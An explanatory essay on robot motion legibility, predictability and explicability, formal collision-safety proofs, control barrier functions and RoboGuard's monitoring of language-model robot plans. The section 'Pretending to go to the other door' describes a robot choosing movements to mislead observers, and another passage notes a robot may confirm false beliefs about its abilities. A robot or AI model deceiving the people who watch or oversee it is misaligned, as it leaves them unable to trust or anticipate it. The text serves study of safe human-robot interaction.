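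Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. Let C[ξ] be the cost of a path ξ, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to economise on, such as distance. Then

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the robot's real goal, and f(t) gives more weight to the early part of the path, when the observer most needs the information. The probability that she assigns to a goal G when the robot has gone from its start S to a point Q is

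P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

Here V_G(x) is the lowest cost of getting from x to G, P(G) is how likely she thought G was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. A goal is likely if the robot's path so far is an efficient way to get there.

Suppose the nurse thinks the two doors equally likely, and the best path to either has a cost of 5. The robot is going to the right-hand door:

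| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 2 | 2.3 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the right-hand door | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the left-hand door | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Weight of the right-hand door | e^(5 − 2 − 3.0) = 1 | e^(5 − 2.3 − 3.1) = 0.67 |
| Weight of the left-hand door | e^(5 − 2 − 3.5) = 0.61 | e^(5 − 2.3 − 4.6) = 0.15 |
| Probability of the right-hand door | 0.62 | 0.82 |

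Swinging out raises the probability she gives to the correct door from 0.62 to 0.82, but it also raises the robot's total path cost from 5 to 5.4 and lowers its predictability score by a third.

These probabilities depend only on the difference between the remaining costs to the two doors, because the cost so far is the same for both. A robot that maximised legibility alone could therefore veer further and further to the right, and Dragan and Srinivasa show that in simple cases its path can become arbitrarily unpredictable. They therefore set a limit, β, on the total cost of the path.

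### A dot, a robot and a person

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two formulas on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person moved towards one of two goals that were close together. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their drawing. Others didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

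On average, people rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible one. But this didn't hold for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas work only if the designer has guessed correctly what the observer expects, and for an unfamiliar machine there may be no single right guess.

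Legible paths helped people identify the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, people averaged 6.75 with legible paths and 5.73 with predictable ones. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The effect was small, though it may be larger where people's safety depends on paying attention.

Another 320 people watched the dot follow one of seven paths, each with a different limit on its cost. Legibility improved as the limit rose to 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal when the limit was 320 than when it was 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

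### Making tea with a robot

People who work with a robot have to do more than guess its goal from a video. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone did the task with three kinds of motion:

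- Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything, but with odd twists and turns. From a small set of such paths, the researchers chose the least legible.
- Predictable motion went directly to the cup.
- Legible motion exaggerated the path to show which cup the robot was reaching for.

All three took the same time. When two possible cups were close together, people identified the right one 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference.

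People did not complete orders significantly faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. Videos showed some people hesitating and looking back at the robot to check that they had guessed correctly, which used up some of the time they had gained. Even so, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. Functional motion was clearly the worst on both measures of time.

Participants also tended to say that they would have expected the legible motion, although it was less direct. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising whatever had made the task easy. When 16 other people watched videos without having to infer a goal, they chose the direct motion as closer to their expectations about 70 per cent of the time. Asking users whether a robot is predictable may therefore measure how easy it was to work with.

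Most participants kept working beside the arm even when it moved erratically. The researchers suggest that participants may have overtrusted it because they were in a laboratory, which may also explain why volunteers followed a lost robot through smoke. Some people saw intentions in the functional motion. One complained that the robot had "tricked me", although its path came from a program that searches partly at random.

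### A detour that makes no sense

A robot can surprise people even when they know where it is going. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines explicability as how closely a robot's plan matches what an observer expects when she knows its goal. Explicability therefore depends on her model of the robot, including what she thinks it can do. In the paper's example, a robot takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm sees only the detour. The robot could avoid puzzling her by taking the route she expects, if it can do so safely, or by explaining the problem with its arm.

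Explicability is close to what Dragan and colleagues call predictability. Chakraborti and colleagues instead call a plan predictable if an observer can work out its remaining steps from the steps so far. If two equally short corridors lead to a ward, either route is explicable, but a nurse can't predict which one the robot will take. If it then enters a long corridor with no side doors, she can predict the rest of its route without knowing why it went that way.

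Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, bring explicability, legibility and predictability into one calculation. The observer has several hypotheses about the robot, such as that it is going to the left-hand or the right-hand door. She also has an "unknown" hypothesis, that she doesn't understand the robot at all or that it has broken down. Under this hypothesis, every possible behaviour has the same small probability. She updates all these hypotheses as she watches, and the three measures depend on the result:

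- Explicability is the total probability of all the hypotheses except "unknown".
- Legibility is the total probability of those hypotheses, again excluding "unknown", that have the robot's goal right.
- Predictability is the probability she gives to what the robot will in fact do next.

Legibility can't be higher than explicability, because every hypothesis that counts towards the first also counts towards the second. The example of the two doors shows why this matters. Give the "unknown" hypothesis a fixed weight of 0.05, and add a third path on which the robot wanders so far that it has already spent 6, with 3.1 still to go to the right-hand door and 6.1 to the left-hand one:

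| Path | Right-hand door, without "unknown" | Right-hand door, with "unknown" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Exaggerated | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Wandering | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The wandering path scores as the clearest of the three under the original formula. Once the nurse can suspect that the robot has broken down, that path becomes the least clear. This fits the dot experiment, in which people who saw the most exaggerated path began to doubt that the dot was going to either goal.

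Sreedharan and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures of an office robot. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing something else. The pictures also showed a plant and a bin. When the robot took a sensible route to the coffee, 28 of 31 people identified its goal. Another group saw a roundabout route that ruled out the mail. Under the older formula, this would be strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of the 30 people thought the robot was after neither. The researchers didn't run a version without the plant, the bin and the hint about other tasks, so it isn't clear how much these contributed.

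In a smaller study, people found the same kind of detour slightly more surprising when the robot had more good routes to choose from (8.2 versus 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10). The analysis included only 22 responses, so the evidence is weak, but it makes sense that people judge a route partly by the alternatives.

### Pretending to go to the other door

A robot that can calculate what people will infer from its movements can also use the calculation to mislead them. Sreedharan and colleagues score deception as

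deception ∝ −P(truth | behaviour)

so a deceptive robot chooses movements that make the truth look unlikely. Suppose the medicine robot is carrying morphine, and the hospital doesn't want a thief to know that it will use the left-hand door. The robot could start along the exaggerated path to the right and then turn left. Just before it turns, the original formula gives the right-hand door a probability of 0.82. The trick raises the cost of the journey from 5 to 2.3 + 4.6 = 6.9.

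The robot could also hide its goal without suggesting a false one, by steering between the doors so that both remain equally likely for as long as possible. But if the thief has a copy of the planning software, he can run it once for each door and compare the results with what he saw. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan secure if the software would produce the same visible behaviour whichever possible goal was the real one.

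Explicable behaviour can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot that always acts as people expect may confirm a false belief about how it works, and suggest that one might regard this as a white lie. It could still be dangerous. If a robot can't see behind itself but always moves as though it can, a nurse who thinks it can has no reason to learn otherwise, and might step in close behind it.

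An observer can't tell from a robot's movement alone whether it accurately shows what the robot will do. Clear movements are therefore good grounds for trust only if she has some other reason to think the robot's designers meant them to be accurate, much as a car's indicator is useful only because most drivers turn the way they signal.

### Stopping before anyone arrives

Engineers can prove that a robot won't run into people without knowing how those people interpret its movements. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the theorem prover KeYmaera to verify a broad class of controllers for wheeled robots. They modelled the robot's physical motion as well as its software, so the proofs also cover what happens between the robot's decisions.

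Several kinds of safety can be proved for robots that move among people. One is "passive safety", which means that the robot has already stopped if a collision happens. The proof allows people and objects to move in any direction and turn at any time, as long as they stay below a known top speed.

Suppose the medicine robot is moving at 1 m/s and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s². A porter may be pushing a bed towards it at up to 1.5 m/s. The worst case is as follows:

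1. The robot accelerates until its next decision. It travels 0.105 metres and reaches 1.1 m/s.
2. It then brakes, which takes 0.55 seconds and another 0.30 metres.
3. In those 0.65 seconds, the bed travels 0.98 metres.
4. The robot may therefore accelerate only if the bed is more than 1.38 metres away. Otherwise it has to brake.

In general, the distance must satisfy

d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

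where v is the robot's speed, b its braking, A its greatest acceleration, ε the longest time between decisions and V the top speed of anything else. The proof holds for any values of these, so an engineer can reuse it for another robot by measuring its brakes. If the robot's estimate of its own position could be wrong by 0.2 metres, the required distance increases by 0.2 metres.

Passive safety is a weaker guarantee than it seems. A robot could stop right in front of the moving bed and still satisfy it, because the bed would then hit the robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a stronger version, "passive friendly safety", in which the robot also leaves others enough room to stop. If the porter takes a second to react and can slow the bed at 1 m/s², the bed needs another 1.5 + 1.5²/2 = 2.6 metres, for a total of 4 metres. If he has that much room and doesn't try to stop, the robot is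 not to blame, much as under the RSS rules for cars.

| | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never hits a stationary object | Nothing else moves |
| Passive safety | The robot touches nothing while it is moving | Their top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves others room to stop | Their top speed, reaction time and braking |
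| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety, except for things that come from where the robot can't see | Their top speed |

A robot that never left its charging bay would be passively safe, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robots can get somewhere. For instance, suppose the medicine robot is stationary, 10 metres from the edge of its goal area, and has to approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. In an empty corridor, any deadline longer than

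0.5/1 + 10/0.5 + 0.5/2 + 0.1 = 20.85 seconds

is enough. The terms are the time to reach the approach speed, to drive to the goal area, to stop and to react to the order.

A robot can be proved to get across a junction only if the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, because a stopped vehicle could block the junction. In a crowded corridor, nothing guarantees that people will keep moving, so a robot that needs 1.4 metres of clear floor before it can speed up may spend a long time waiting.

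### Slowing down as the gap closes

Control barrier functions offer a smoother way of keeping a robot away from people. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern version in the 2010s. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The states where h is at least zero are the safe set. The robot may use only commands that satisfy

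dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall. It can never drop below h(0) × e^(−γt), which is always positive, so a robot that starts safely inside the set stays there.

Suppose the robot has to keep at least 0.5 metres from a visitor who is standing still. Let h be the distance between them minus 0.5. If the robot drives straight at her at speed u, h falls at the same rate, so with γ at 1 per second, the limit is

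u ≤ distance − 0.5

The robot may approach a person at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away and up to 0.25 m/s at 0.75 metres, and it must stop at half a metre. A small runtime monitor checks each command from the robot's main software and changes it as little as possible to meet the limit. At 0.75 metres, the monitor leaves a command to drive at 0.2 m/s unchanged but reduces a command to drive at 0.8 m/s to 0.25 m/s.

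Suppose the visitor walks towards the robot at 0.4 m/s. At 0.75 metres, the limit becomes 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 m/s, so the robot has to back away from her. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee fails. Engineers therefore have to show that a permitted command always exists, which can be the hardest part of the work. This simple h also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so an h for a real robot would have to allow for braking distance. Passive safety avoids the problem of the wall by letting the robot stop, even if she then walks into it.

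### Errands from a language model

A robot could keep half a metre from everybody and still park in front of a fire exit. This kind of mistake is more of a concern when a language model turns spoken requests into plans, because nobody has written the plans in advance.

RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues presented in 2025, is a runtime monitor for robots of this kind. It works in two steps. First, a separate language model combines general safety rules with a description of the robot's surroundings and writes specifications in temporal logic. For example, a rule against blocking emergency exits might become

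G ¬(parked at door 4)

A second program then compares the robot's plan with these specifications. If the plan conflicts with them, the program makes a new plan that satisfies the specifications and stays as close as possible to the request.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot. It cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. This is an impressive reduction, particularly because the tests used deliberately harmful plans. The researchers report no loss of performance on safe plans.

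Like VeriGuard, RoboGuard depends on a language model being given the right facts. If the description of the building doesn't mention that door 4 is an emergency exit, RoboGuard will approve a plan to park there. It also checks plans rather than individual movements, so a hospital would still need something like a barrier function to control how fast the robot approaches people.

### The engineer and the visitor

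The engineer who verified the medicine robot knows that it will stop before it touches anyone moving at up to 1.5 m/s, but a visitor who meets it in the corridor doesn't. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* argues that people will trust a robot to react safely only if it obviously does so, and that this may take a considerably larger margin than safety requires. A robot that always brakes at the last permitted moment would satisfy the proof, but the visitor might jump out of its way and be injured by a passing trolley, which the proof doesn't cover because it is limited to collisions with the robot.

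Legible motion would help the nurse in the lobby step aside calmly, but it guarantees nothing, since she still gave the wrong door a probability of 18 per cent after seeing the exaggerated path. Legible motion also doesn't help someone who is looking at a phone, whereas the proof still protects him.

Making a robot's movements legible can also conflict with keeping it a verified distance from obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path passed closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that path best showed which of two goals the robot was heading for. Engineers can resolve this by letting the robot exaggerate its movements only when it has more than the verified distance to spare. A visitor would then get the clearest signal in an open lobby and very little in a narrow corridor, where she might need it more.

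Changes in people's behaviour can also make a proof's assumptions false. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that people become less cautious with machines as they get used to them. In the robot's first week, porters may slow down whenever they see it. Once they have learned that it always gives way, they may start to hurry past with beds at 2 m/s. The robot would then need a distance of 1.71 metres instead of the 1.38 calculated earlier. The hospital could have the robot record how fast people move near it, and increase the distance before somebody gets hurt.
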